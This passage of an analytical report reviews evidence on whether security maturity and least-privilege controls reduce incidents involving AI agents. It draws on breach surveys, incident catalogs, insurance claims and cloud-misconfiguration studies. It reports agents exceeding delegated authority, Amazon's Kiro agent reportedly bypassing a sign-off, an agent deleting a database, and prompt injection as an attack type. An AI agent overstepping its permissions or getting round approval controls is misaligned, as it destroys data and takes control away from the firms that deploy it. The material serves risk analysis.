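Even if the questions matched, the study would have a more serious problem because it includes only firms that suffered a breach. It therefore compares breaches that involved AI with breaches that did not.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 careful firms, 10 have an AI breach and 40 have an ordinary breach. In a group of 1,000 careless firms, 50 have an AI breach and 200 have an ordinary breach. Carelessness multiplies the risk of an AI breach by five. But a researcher who studies only the breached firms will find that AI accounts for one breach in five in both groups and conclude that careful practices make no difference.

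The error can also go the other way. If firms with AI access controls are mostly large companies that attract many ordinary attacks, AI incidents will be a small share of their breaches even if the controls do nothing. Emerging Europe reports that the researchers chose their sample by judgment and think it leans toward firms with mature security programs. They also didn't test whether the firms that declined to take part differed from those that did.

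Cybersecurity Dive (2026) quotes IBM's researchers as calling the outcome of weak identity controls "predictable". It may well be, for the reasons given in the previous section, but the study can't confirm this. An attack on an AI model or application also differs from a mistake by an agent. The costliest types of attack in the study were prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the AI to follow, and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs confidential training data from a model's answers. If an agent deleted a database while trying to help, that might not count as a breach.

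The breakdown of causes is more useful for the thesis. The two most common causes were cloud misconfigurations affecting AI and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins, at 27 percent each. IBM found similar incident rates for open-source models and those from outside vendors, and concludes that management matters more than the choice to build or buy. That fits the chain from error to loss. But a firm can secure its model and still misconfigure its cloud account, so these figures concern general IT practice as much as anything specific to AI.

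### Cost and unsanctioned AI

IBM's study also estimates how some practices affect the cost of a breach. Radiant Logic's *The AI Tipping Point Is an Identity Tipping Point* (2026), a blog post by an identity software vendor, lists two of these estimates. Excessive privileges and poor role management are associated with an extra $177,313 per breach, and badly managed secrets and keys with an extra $198,933. Each is about 4 percent of the average breach cost of $4.99 million. The estimates apply to breaches that have already happened, so they belong to the loss per incident in the formula for expected loss. They don't measure how often breaches happen.

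They probably don't isolate the effect of each practice either. Emerging Europe notes that the study measures each factor separately and does not establish causes. A firm that grants too many privileges is likely to manage its keys badly too, so adding the two amounts would count some of the same weakness twice.

The study's evidence on inventories concerns shadow AI, the AI tools that staff use without the firm's approval. Emerging Europe reports that incidents involving shadow AI reached 43 percent in the 2026 study, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and that breaches involving it cost $5.39 million on average. Only 29 percent of organizations regularly audited for unapproved AI. These numbers are consistent with the idea that firms can't protect tools they don't know about. However, the study draws a new sample each year, and firms can only report incidents with shadow tools they have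 found. In the 2025 edition, 11 percent of organizations didn't know whether they had had such an incident. Firms with good inventories may therefore report more incidents, which would make keeping an inventory look harmful even if it helps.

### Autonomy and breaches at 3,006 firms

Srinivas and Zhang (2026), in *How Human-AI Decision Rights Shape Cybersecurity*, studied the question using job postings and panel data rather than security chiefs' memories. They used a language model to classify firms' job postings by the AI strategy they implied, distinguishing an autonomous strategy, which gives AI authority to decide, from an advisory strategy, which leaves decisions to people. They then linked the classifications to panel data on 3,006 American firms, which follow the same firms over time and so let researchers compare a firm with its own past as well as with other firms.

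The autonomous strategy raised the risk of a data breach, and the advisory strategy lowered it. Both effects were stronger at firms that had deployed AI more deeply. The result hardest to reconcile with the maturity thesis is that stronger AI governance did not offset the added risk of autonomous AI. It did, however, increase the security benefits of advisory AI.

This is weak evidence against the claim that mature firms can run agents more safely, because AI governance can mean policies, committees and compliance staff as well as least privilege, monitored logs and tested backups. A rule that managers must approve each AI project would do little to stop an approved agent from using a forgotten access key. Firms may also strengthen governance because they know their autonomous systems are risky, which would hide some of the benefit of governance.

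The outcome is also a poor match for agent incidents, because Srinivas and Zhang studied data breaches of every kind, most of which may have had nothing to do with the firm's AI. Job postings show what a firm wants to build or staff, which may differ from what it runs. The paper's abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so readers can't tell from it whether an autonomous strategy doubles the risk or raises it by 2 percent. The findings suggest that the authority a firm gives its AI matters, and that some kinds of governance may not offset the risk.

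In *Disaggregating AI Disclosures*, Jun (2026) sorted the discussion of AI in companies' 10-K filings into seven areas of use and tested which were associated with later data breaches. 10-K filings are the annual reports that companies listed in the United States must submit to the securities regulator. An emphasis on customer engagement had the strongest positive association with later breaches, while the relationship for risk management was ambiguous.

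Jun's theory is very close to the maturity thesis. Jun argues that each use of AI has its own security demands, and that the risk of a breach rises when those demands exceed a firm's capacity for monitoring and governance. The analysis measures those demands through the uses that firms emphasize. A full test would also measure each firm's capacity, to see whether customer-facing AI is more dangerous at firms that can't monitor it.

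Together, the two papers make simple comparisons between mature and immature firms less convincing. Suppose mature firms only use AI for advice and keep it away from customers, while immature firms let it act and talk to the public. The mature firms would have fewer breaches even if their access controls made no difference. The opposite is also possible, since a firm with good controls may feel safe enough to give its agents riskier work.

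### Why catalogs of failures yield no rates

Public catalogs contain far more detail about agents than the surveys do. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of sources, including security advisories, court records and the press, found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. The researchers' employer sells products for securing agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

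Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, Kumar and colleagues found that the share with actual harm was 8 percent for assistants, 8 percent for systems that needed approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous systems and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones. They warn against reading these figures as proof that removing human approval makes agents almost seven times as dangerous, and their counts support the warning.

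The records are of two kinds. Some cover events that happened in use, either attacks or failures without an attacker. The rest cover weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated, and these almost never involve harm, because the purpose is to find a flaw before it hurts anyone.

| Autonomy | Records | Share that describe events in use | Share with actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% |
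| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 31% | 24% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 56% | 54% |

The last two columns are nearly the same. Harm looks rare among assistants mainly because researchers have published so many flaws in them. At every level, most records of events in use involve harm: six of seven for assistants, both for systems that needed approval, 40 of 52 for semi-autonomous systems and 30 of 33 for fully autonomous ones. When Kumar and colleagues used the full catalog and gave each level the same mix of events, the shares involving harm became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent. The shares no longer rise steeply with autonomy, though some groups are too small to support even this comparison.

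Another of their checks shows the same problem. Of the 336 records, 75 came from one independent research site, and none of those 75 involved actual harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with harm from 24 to 31 percent, even though the agents are no more dangerous.

A failure rate needs a denominator, such as the number of deployed agents or the number of actions they took, and a catalog of failures has none. The registry would look the same whether fully autonomous agents caused harm once in a thousand tasks or once in ten million, provided the same events became public. It would also need to record how each firm had set up its agent to answer the maturity question, which it seldom can. The agent's level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and for 390 of them the sources don't show whether any control worked. Kumar and colleagues therefore exclude both tool privilege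 and control outcomes from their analysis.

### How 695 incidents went wrong

A larger collection has the same limits but is more informative about what people could have done. For *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) selected 695 incidents from two public repositories with 3,754 records in total. They excluded research demonstrations and required an actual failure or harm, then sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, allowing more than one type per incident.

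Several types of incident correspond to stages between an error and a loss. In 261 incidents, an agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. In 152, nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or other people. In 60, someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop it, and in 42, the people affected could not repair the result.

The agent's autonomy makes the biggest difference to whether people have time to stop an incident. Of the 60 incidents without time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. People had no time to intervene in 22 percent of high-autonomy incidents, compared with 1 percent of the others. These are shares of known failures, so they can't show how often an autonomous agent acts too fast for its supervisor to intervene. But they suggest that a firm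 running autonomous agents should put more effort into limits that take effect before an action and less into monitoring for problems.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what a person can see, stop and undo depends on how a firm deploys an agent, and that a better model alone may not fix a failure. Their conclusion is close to the maturity thesis, and the incidents illustrate it well. But the collection leaves out deployments where the same settings caused no trouble, so it can't show how much a setting changes the risk.

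It also covers more than agents in firms. The incidents go back to 2016 and involve voice assistants, companion chatbots and, in a fatal crash, a Tesla on Autopilot. Nearly two-thirds involve systems with low autonomy. High-autonomy incidents come mostly from the later years, so differences between low- and high-autonomy incidents partly reflect newer technology.

The collection isn't complete even for the two repositories. When the team checked 280 of the records its search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of the total. None of the 23 required a new failure category, so the omissions matter more for counting than for classification.

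Even for a well-known incident, published accounts can differ on whether the firm had the relevant control. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's Kiro agent bypassed a required two-person sign-off, whereas The Decoder reported that no rule required a second person to review its changes. A researcher counting incidents at firms with and without approval rules couldn't tell from published reports whether Amazon's control failed or didn't exist.

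### Which data would test the strong form

The sources have different gaps, and none of them combines the three things that a test of the strong form needs.

| Source | Firms without incidents | Firms' controls | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleport | Included | Respondents' own judgment | Not measured |
| IBM | Only if they had another breach | Respondents' own judgment | Not measured |
| Srinivas and Zhang | Included | AI governance | Depth of AI deployment |
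| Kumar and colleagues | None | Mostly unreported | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | None | Not recorded consistently | Not measured |

The weak form has moderate support for one practice, access control. Teleport's result holds when unconfirmed incidents are removed, and IBM's figures probably show the same pattern. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because respondents in both judged their own controls after the fact, and both companies profit from the answer. These sources do not compare incident rates for logging, change control or tested recovery. The strong form remains a reasonable prediction based on how agents and permissions work.

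A proper test would start with a group of firms, most of which have had no incident, and assess their controls before anything goes wrong. The data should come from the firms' systems. For example, a cloud provider's permission records can show how many services an agent's credential can reach and how many it has used in the past month, which is a better measure of excess access than a manager's opinion. The test would also need the number of agents, the number of actions they take and some measure of how risky their work is. Researchers would count only events that caused harm, using one definition for every firm, and record near misses separately to see which controls caught them.

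The sample would have to be much larger than Teleport's, because harmful incidents are rarer than suspected ones. Suppose 4 percent of firms with broad permissions have a harmful agent incident in a year, and narrow permissions cut this to 2 percent. Researchers would need about 1,100 firms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Telephone interviews on that scale would be expensive, but large cloud providers have many more customers than that and already hold most of the necessary records.

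A provider could even run an experiment. Suppose it planned to change the default for new credentials so that an agent could read and edit records but could delete them only if the customer requested that permission. It could give the new default to a randomly chosen half of its customers three months before the rest. Both halves would have about the same mix of firms by size and carefulness, so a difference in deleted databases per million agent actions would be an effect of the default.

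## Do security controls prevent incidents in general?

Ordinary security controls probably prevent incidents, even though in simple comparisons firms with more controls often report more incidents. In an official Israeli survey from 2020 and 2021, firms that took six basic precautions were about 10 percentage points more likely to have dealt with a cyberattack in the past year than comparable firms that did not. American hospitals that owned more security technology also had more data breaches. This older evidence is much more extensive than the evidence on AI agents, but it is only useful once we can explain these results.

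### Why careful firms can look worse

One explanation is reverse causality, in which a firm buys controls because it was attacked, so attacks and controls appear together. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. It matched each of 102 American organizations that had disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 with a firm of similar size in the same industry that had no attack on record, and used a commercial database to identify each firm's security products. In 2018, before the attacks, both groups' products covered an average of about 1.5 of the five functions then in NIST's framework. By 2022, the attacked firms covered 2.4 and the others 1.9. A researcher with only the 2022 data would find that the attacked firms were better protected.

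In the 2018 figures, firms that were soon attacked owned as many security products as the others, which casts doubt on the idea that buying these products prevents attacks. The samples are small, though, and the database lists what a firm has installed, not whether anyone configured it properly or read its alerts.

Better-run firms also detect more of their incidents. Suppose one firm has 10 incidents in a year and detects 90 percent of them, while another has 30 and detects 20 percent. The first reports nine incidents and the second reports six, so the first appears to have 50 percent more incidents even though it had a third as many. This detection bias is smallest for harms that nobody can miss, such as a deleted customer database.

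Attackers also prefer firms with more to steal and more ways in, and these are the firms most likely to have a security department. In the Israeli survey, more than 80 percent of large firms with high revenue, a risky industry and a significant internet presence had dealt with an attack, compared with 20 percent of small firms with little online presence.

Teleport's survey found that over-privileged firms reported more incidents than least-privilege firms. Reverse causality and detection bias can't explain this gap, because both would have narrowed it. A firm that restricted its AI after an incident would have counted as a least-privilege firm with an incident, and careful firms would have noticed more of their incidents. The more serious doubts are that firms may have run different numbers of agents and that an incident may have changed how they judged their AI's access.

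Ratings made from outside a firm avoid some of these problems, because they don't depend on the firm's opinion of itself. *The impact of cyber security management practices* (Caro Rincon and Ordóñez, 2023) used ratings from the company Bitsight for 2,571 listed companies. The rate of publicly disclosed incidents was 2.6 times as high in the lowest-rated fifth of companies as in the highest-rated fifth. Larger companies had more incidents, as the attractiveness argument predicts. Bitsight sells these ratings and also supplied the list of incidents, so independent data would make the result more convincing.

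### An Israeli test of cause and effect

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to separate cause from effect. It uses the survey mentioned above, which Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics ran with the National Cyber Directorate. Participation was compulsory, and 81 percent of the 2,500 selected firms responded. The survey excluded finance, health, education and agriculture, as well as firms with ten or fewer employees.

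Each firm stated which of 20 security measures it used and whether it had had to handle any cyberattack in the past 12 months. Gandal and colleagues singled out six basic precautions:

- a strong password policy
- up-to-date systems
- two-factor authentication
- detection of malicious software
- software that its manufacturer still supports
- encryption

The analysis covered the 993 firms that knew of the Directorate's security directives. Of these, 46 percent had handled an attack and 37 percent used all six precautions.

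In an ordinary regression that held size, revenue, industry and use of online services constant, each additional security measure was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident, and having all six basic precautions with a 9.5-point higher chance. This puzzling association remained despite the adjustment for how attractive each firm was as a target. The survey didn't record when firms adopted their precautions, so many may have done so after an attack.

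To get around this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how many precautions a firm takes but has no other connection with its incidents. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directives. Of the firms surveyed, 384 said they had, and the other 609 had implemented them partly or not at all. The Directorate issued the directives in June 2017, well before the period in which the survey counted attacks, so firms that followed them had probably adopted their precautions before then.

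The calculation amounts to a division:

> effect of the precautions = difference in incident rate between implementers and other firms ÷ difference in how many of them use the precautions

After the same adjustments as before, implementers were 15.4 points more likely to use all six precautions. The published estimates imply that they were also 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack. Dividing −5.8 by 15.4 gives −0.38, so the sign reverses, and adopting all six precautions lowers the chance of an incident by 38 points.

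For the riskiest large firms, those with high revenue that use cloud services and sell online, this means the chance of an incident falls from 80 to 42 percent. In a second version of the analysis, using 18 of the 20 measures instead of 13 lowers that chance from 81 to 58 percent.

These numbers are much less precise than they look. The method attributes a difference of about six points entirely to the extra 15 firms in every hundred that use the precautions, which enlarges the difference and any error in it by the same factor. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The two-sided p-value is 0.09, which many researchers would call suggestive.

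### Can the instrument be trusted?

The method is valid only if implementing the directives affects incidents solely through the precautions. Gandal and colleagues treat implementation as a sign of vigilance and think it reasonable that vigilance works only through the precautions, but that is a strong assumption. A vigilant firm probably also investigates odd logins and promptly removes former employees' accounts, and six yes-or-no answers can't capture all of that. Firms with all six precautions used 18 of the 20 measures on average, compared with 13 for other firms, so the estimate for the six may include the effects of several other measures.

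The incident rates in the raw data fit more than one explanation.

| | Implemented the directives | Did not fully implement them |
|---|---|---|
| All six basic precautions | 47% | 65% |
| Not all six | 38% | 41% |

Gandal and colleagues attribute the 18-point gap in the top row to timing, since firms that had all six precautions but didn't follow the directives may have adopted the precautions after an attack. But firms that followed the directives may also have run the same precautions better. The survey has no adoption dates, so it can't separate these two explanations.

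If the second explanation is right, the study overstates the effect of the six precautions, which weakens the case for using them as a checklist, but it still supports the broader claim about organizational maturity. A firm that buys two-factor authentication but exempts its executives has the precaution without its full protection.

Gandal and colleagues have a different doubt about their instrument, which is that some firms may have implemented the directives because they had been attacked. This would make implementers look worse and the estimate too small, so the researchers conclude that the true effect is probably larger than the one they report. However, if vigilant firms also prevent incidents through unlisted habits, the estimate would be too large, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

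The outcome is also broader than harm, because it includes attempted attacks that a security team had to deal with. Only about 10 percent of the firms that handled an attack, roughly 46 firms, reported any damage, and Gandal and colleagues did not analyze damage separately. The survey also excluded accidents. It therefore offers fairly good evidence that vigilant firms have fewer attacks to deal with, but very little evidence about losses.

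### Hospitals that bought more security

American hospitals are useful for this research because the law requires them to disclose breaches and there is detailed data on their technology. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013. The study counted how many security technologies each one used, such as encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanning, and matched the counts to 938 breaches.

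The researchers expected hospitals with more technology to have fewer breaches, but found the opposite. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40 percent higher odds of a breach. Because breaches might have led hospitals to adopt more technology, the researchers tested whether one year's technology predicted later breaches and whether breaches predicted later technology. The results were similar in both directions. They suggest that hospitals that publicize advanced security may attract hackers who want to boast of defeating it, or may signal that they have more data worth stealing.

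Part of the association may come from how Angst and colleagues counted breaches. When a hospital chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, reasoning that most chains share patient records. A hospital in a large chain therefore had many more chances to count as breached. If large chains also buy more security technology, that alone could produce the association.

The paper's explanation is that some hospitals integrate security into daily work (substantive adoption) while others install it mainly to satisfy outsiders (symbolic adoption). In its model, more technology was associated with a rising risk of breaches among symbolic adopters, while the risk among substantive adopters stayed roughly flat after the first year. Smaller, older and for-profit hospitals were more likely to be symbolic adopters.

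This is only limited support for the maturity thesis, because the argument is partly circular. Nobody inspected how the hospitals used their technology. A statistical model sorted them into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time, and Angst and colleagues then interpreted the groups as symbolic and substantive adopters. One group would therefore be expected to have more breaches. The hospital characteristics that predict group membership provide some independent support, but an old, small hospital may have trouble with security for many reasons besides a wish to keep up appearances.

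*How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013) describes a five-year study of 2,386 American hospitals that compared security investments made before any breach with those made in response to one. The proactive investments were associated with lower failure rates and were more cost-effective. That is what one would expect if controls work and reverse causality hides their effect. But a hospital that invests after a breach has already shown some weakness, and one that invests early may have better managers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the investment.

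The two hospital studies reach different conclusions about whether timing matters, perhaps partly because their breach counts differ. Angst and colleagues found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while the other study found 234 in the same period.

*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a smaller study of 243 hospitals, found that complying with regulations improved actual security in operationally immature hospitals but had no effect in mature ones. A plausible explanation is that the rules make immature hospitals do things that mature ones already do. If so, a control's average effect across all firms understates its effect on the firms that need it most.

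### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurance records have an advantage over surveys because a claim is a documented event. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, combined firms' answers to a long security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. In that year, 9.6 percent of the organizations had an event, a figure that includes notices about incidents that never led to an insured loss.

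For each control, Marsh McLennan divided the chance of an event at firms without it by the chance at firms with it. A ratio of 2 means firms without the control had events twice as often. The highest ratio was 5.58, for hardening, which means applying secure settings to all systems. The question was whether a firm's tools enforce and restore those settings, so the control defends against misconfiguration. Managing administrator rights on employees' computers, the item closest to least privilege, had a ratio of 2.92. Monitoring by a security operations center and a target of patching high-severity flaws within seven days each had a ratio of 2.19.

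Multifactor authentication did surprisingly little by itself. Firms that required it for remote logins had slightly fewer events (a ratio of 1.25), but firms that required it for administrator accounts or sensitive data had slightly more (0.85 and 0.84). Firms that required it in all three places did better, with a ratio of 1.44. Partial coverage may help little because attackers can get in where it is missing.

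A high ratio does not make a control the best target for policy, because most firms may already have it. If the ratios were causal, the share of events that universal adoption would prevent would be:

> share prevented = 1 − 1 ÷ (share of firms with the control + share without it × ratio)

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, 96 have an event in a year and 960 have already hardened their systems. The ratio implies that about 8 percent of the hardened firms have an event, compared with 45 percent of the other 40, which account for about 18 events. If those 40 firms hardened their systems and their rate fell to 8 percent, they would have three events, and the total would drop from 96 to 81.

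Fast patching has a much lower ratio, but only 240 of the 1,000 firms aim for it. Lowering the rate among the other 760 firms from about 11 percent to 5 percent would cut the total from 96 to about 50.

| Control | Ratio | Firms that have it | Events prevented by universal adoption, if causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Managing administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
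| Logging and monitoring | 2.19 | 88% | 12% |
| High-severity patching within seven days | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |

The last column adds up to about 130 percent, so the savings must overlap. Marsh McLennan considered each control in isolation and warns that the controls tend to occur together. A firm that lacks hardening probably lacks other protections too, so the ratio for hardening includes their effects. This is especially likely for hardening because the 4 percent of firms without it are unusual.

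The patching results also suggest that some controls are partly markers of a well-run firm. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, so fixing them quickly should matter more, yet a seven-day target for critical flaws had a ratio of only 1.57. About half of firms set that target for critical flaws, while only a quarter set it for high-severity ones. A firm that fixes even its high-severity flaws within a week probably does many other things well.

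Industry accounts for some of the differences too. Schools and universities had an event rate of 18.8 percent, compared with 7 percent in manufacturing, and several of the controls were less common there. The ratios don't adjust for industry. Firms also had a reason to overstate their controls, because insurers could refuse to cover those with missing controls.

Even a causal ratio might not hold if every firm adopted the control, because attackers who give up on a well-protected firm may move to a weaker one. The control would then protect its owner without reducing the total number of attacks. The hospital evidence counts against this worry. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a seminar summary of the study that Johnson describes, reports that security investment had larger benefits for whole states than for individual organizations, which suggests that one hospital's precautions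 helped its neighbors.

Later results from the same broker are more modest. In Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), firms that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 percent less likely to have a material event. Each 25-percentage-point increase in the share of computers with endpoint detection, which monitors individual machines for suspicious activity, was associated with a further 10 percent reduction in that likelihood. Firms using phishing-resistant multifactor authentication were 9 percent less likely to have a breach than firms using weaker kinds.

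At 10 percent per step, extending endpoint detection from a quarter of a firm's computers to all of them would cut the likelihood by 27 percent. That is useful, but much smaller than the differences in the 2023 table. However, the earlier report compared firms with and without a control, while much of the later one compares thorough with partial use. Comparing firms by whether they have a control is less informative once nearly all of them have it. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption of endpoint detection had risen from 82 to 91 percent, and that the share of firms with a target time for patching critical flaws had risen from 53 to 89 percent.

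They still differ in how well they run it. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) notes that firms gained more from security monitoring if they kept adjusting its rules, and more from realistic training than from frequent training. Automated patching also did better than manual routines. These findings fit the definition of maturity as consistent practice better than the 2023 ratios do. The result for rehearsals fits too, since practicing what to do after a breach can't directly stop one. Either the exercises lead firms to fix other weaknesses, as the broker suggests, or firms that rehearse were better run to begin with.

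### From attackers to agents that make mistakes

Most of this evidence concerns break-ins, but an agent can do harm without an attack. The Israeli survey excluded accidents, and Stransky's slides in *Quantifying the Cost of Cyber Risk* show that the 2023 insurance study counted only claims attributed to malicious attacks. Neither would have recorded the deletion at PocketOS, which involved no attacker.

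Whether a result applies to agents depends on what the control does. Phishing training, email filtering and multifactor authentication keep intruders out. They can help to stop someone from hijacking an agent, but they don't stop an agent from misreading a credit note, because the firm has already given it a credential. Limits on access restrict an agent that makes a mistake as well as an intruder. The ratio of 2.92 for managing administrator rights therefore suggests the direction of the effect for agents, though there is no reason to expect the same size.

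The effect on mistakes could well be smaller. Temple University's summary reports that hospitals' security investments were more effective against external failures than internal ones, and an agent's error resembles an internal failure. The breaches that Angst and colleagues studied included some without malicious intent, such as those caused by staff who bypassed security rules to work faster, and more technology didn't reduce the total number of breaches. Much security software is designed to detect signs of an intruder, and an agent that deletes records with its own valid credentials may show none.

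Controls could also have a larger effect on agents' mistakes than on attacks, because attackers look for firms with weak defenses and try another route when one fails. When permissions block a simple mistake, such as a wrong payment, the error doesn't move to a competitor or get retried by another route. This advantage shrinks if the agent looks for a way around the refusal.

The largest gap in the insurance evidence is on tested recovery. The 2023 study left backups out of its ratios because it covered only controls that make events less frequent. If an agent deletes a database by mistake, a working backup could matter more than any control in the table.

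## What happened when firms moved to the cloud?

American hospitals that moved data storage to the cloud had more data breaches at first. Over time, the added risk from outside attackers faded, and accidental breaches by insiders became rarer than before the move. Cloud adoption is probably the closest precedent for judging whether inexperienced firms will have more trouble with AI agents. In cloud computing, a firm rents storage and computing power from a provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft and controls many of the settings itself. As with agents, firms of very unequal skill quickly adopted a powerful service that another company had built. The cloud has also existed long enough for researchers to follow its adopters for years.

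### How a storage bucket leaks

The simplest cloud misconfiguration involves a bucket, a top-level folder in a cloud storage service. Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues explain in *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023) that a customer gives the bucket a name nobody else on the service has used and either keeps its contents private, the default, or makes them public. Anyone who knows a public bucket's name can open it. There is no public list of names, so attackers guess them or find them in other data.

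Suppose the wholesaler keeps its product photos in a public bucket because its website has to display them. An employee needs somewhere to put a copy of the customer database and saves it in the same bucket. The storage service is working as designed, but a stranger who guesses the name can now download the database.

Strangers do guess the names of cloud storage buckets. In February 2022, Izhikevich and colleagues set up 112 decoy buckets at Amazon and watched them for six months. Somebody scanned the first one within 40 minutes. Buckets named after companies drew the most attention, with visits from an average of 195 internet addresses each. In several cases, intruders read a planted document and then tried to break into a server it pointed to. A firm that makes a bucket public by mistake therefore has little time to notice the error before strangers find the bucket.

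### How many buckets are open

*Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) is the largest measurement of the problem. The researchers wrote software that learns how people name buckets and guesses more names, much as password-cracking software does. Using these guesses and names from internet traffic records and search engines, they found 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. About 173,000 let anyone list their files. Many of these were public on purpose, but 10.6 percent of them held files that looked sensitive, such as database copies, backups and private keys.

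Some buckets also let strangers add files, which is rarely intentional. Cable and colleagues could check this only for buckets whose permission settings anyone could read.

| Provider | Permissions a customer can set | Public buckets checked | Share that let anyone add files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | More than 100 | 25,587 | 13% |
| Google | 14 | 13,539 | 6% |
| Alibaba | 3 | 123 | 57% |

They attribute Amazon's poor results to its complicated permissions. They found 636 private Amazon buckets whose settings anyone could change, so a stranger could have made them public, and found no such buckets at the other two providers. This supports their explanation, but Alibaba had the simplest permissions and by far the highest share of buckets that accepted strangers' files. The Alibaba sample is tiny, so this doesn't refute the explanation, though it suggests that offering fewer options is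 not enough if one of them is dangerous and easy to choose.

The problem was getting worse at Amazon. Buckets updated in the past year were on average four times as likely to be vulnerable as those last updated ten years earlier. Permissions had become more complex over that time, but Cable and colleagues also point out that cloud services had become easier to start using. If that brought in less skilled customers, the average bucket could have become less safe without any existing customer becoming more careless.

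### Did warnings help?

Strangers sometimes leave a file in an open cloud storage bucket to warn its owner that it is exposed. Cable and colleagues found 7,475 such warnings in 4,769 public buckets. In 46 percent of cases, the owner didn't seem to notice and kept uploading files, sometimes for years.

Cable and colleagues checked all the public buckets again after a month. Owners who had received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely to have closed or deleted their bucket as owners of unwarned buckets last updated that year. But owners whose warnings dated from 2019 or earlier were up to seven times less likely to act than those without a warning. They conclude that such warnings work only in the short term.

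Another explanation for the reversal is that owners who acted on a warning in 2018 had already closed their buckets, so those buckets no longer appeared among the public ones two years later. The ones that remained belonged to people who had ignored the warning or abandoned the bucket. Warnings may therefore work well on attentive owners and hardly at all on the rest. If so, alerts can do little to make up for weak practices, because the firms that most need an alert are the least likely to read it.

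Providers' alerts were also slow. Amazon took four months to tell the researchers that their decoy storage buckets were open, although unwanted visitors had arrived within a day. The researchers also contacted ten organizations whose buckets seemed to expose sensitive information. Six replied, and five of the ten buckets stayed public.

More recent figures come mostly from surveys. In ClearDATA's *2024 State of Healthcare Cloud Security and Compliance Posture Report*, nearly 80 percent of respondents reported at least one misconfiguration in the previous year. ClearDATA sells security services to healthcare organizations, and its figure doesn't measure how often misconfigurations led to harm. IBM's 2026 study found that cloud misconfigurations were a leading cause of incidents involving AI systems.

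### Capital One and Snowflake

Capital One was one of the first large American banks to move to the public cloud, and it had a large technology staff. In March 2019, a former Amazon employee exploited a misconfigured firewall in the bank's cloud systems. The firewall had its own credentials, which the intruder obtained and used to copy files from the bank's storage. The breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada, most of them credit card applicants.

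After the misconfiguration, the main failure was a violation of least privilege, because the firewall could read credit card applications and had no obvious need to. Short-lived credentials and encryption usually help, but here the intruder could use the credentials before they expired, and the stolen access also decrypted the data. Monitoring failed too, since Capital One learned of the theft only when an outsider emailed the bank in July.

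In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million for moving important systems to the cloud before it had an effective process for assessing the risks, and for being slow to fix the weaknesses. Like Amazon's trouble with its Kiro agent, the case shows that technical skill doesn't guarantee good practice around a new tool.

In spring 2024, thieves used stolen passwords to enter customers' accounts at Snowflake, a service where firms store and analyze large amounts of data. Mandiant, the security company that investigated with Snowflake, traced every case it handled to a customer's own credentials and found no evidence of a break-in at Snowflake itself. Malicious software on people's computers had collected the passwords, some as early as 2020. The passwords still worked because customers had not changed them since the theft,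 and the accounts didn't require a second proof of identity.

Snowflake and Mandiant notified about 165 organizations that they might be affected, fewer than 2 percent of Snowflake's nearly 10,000 customers at the time. Customers' own practices might explain why so few were notified, since they all used the same platform, but nobody has published how many of the others also relied on passwords alone. If most did, the 165 were mainly unlucky in which computers the malware had infected.

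### Hospitals in their first years with the cloud

Cases like these show how customers' settings fail, but not whether moving to the cloud made firms less safe overall. *Dark Clouds on the Horizon?* (Li, Kettinger and Yoo, 2024) examines this question in American hospitals and separates the short-term effects of cloud storage from the long-term ones.

| Type of breach | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
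| By outsiders | More | No clear difference |
| By insiders, accidentally | More | Fewer |
| By insiders, maliciously | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The paper's explanation is that when a hospital first adopts cloud storage, its managers concentrate on making it work and give security less attention. Later they have time for security and know better what to watch for. The results for insiders fit this explanation, because staff make more mistakes while they are learning a new system, but an employee who wants to steal records doesn't need the hospital to be inexperienced.

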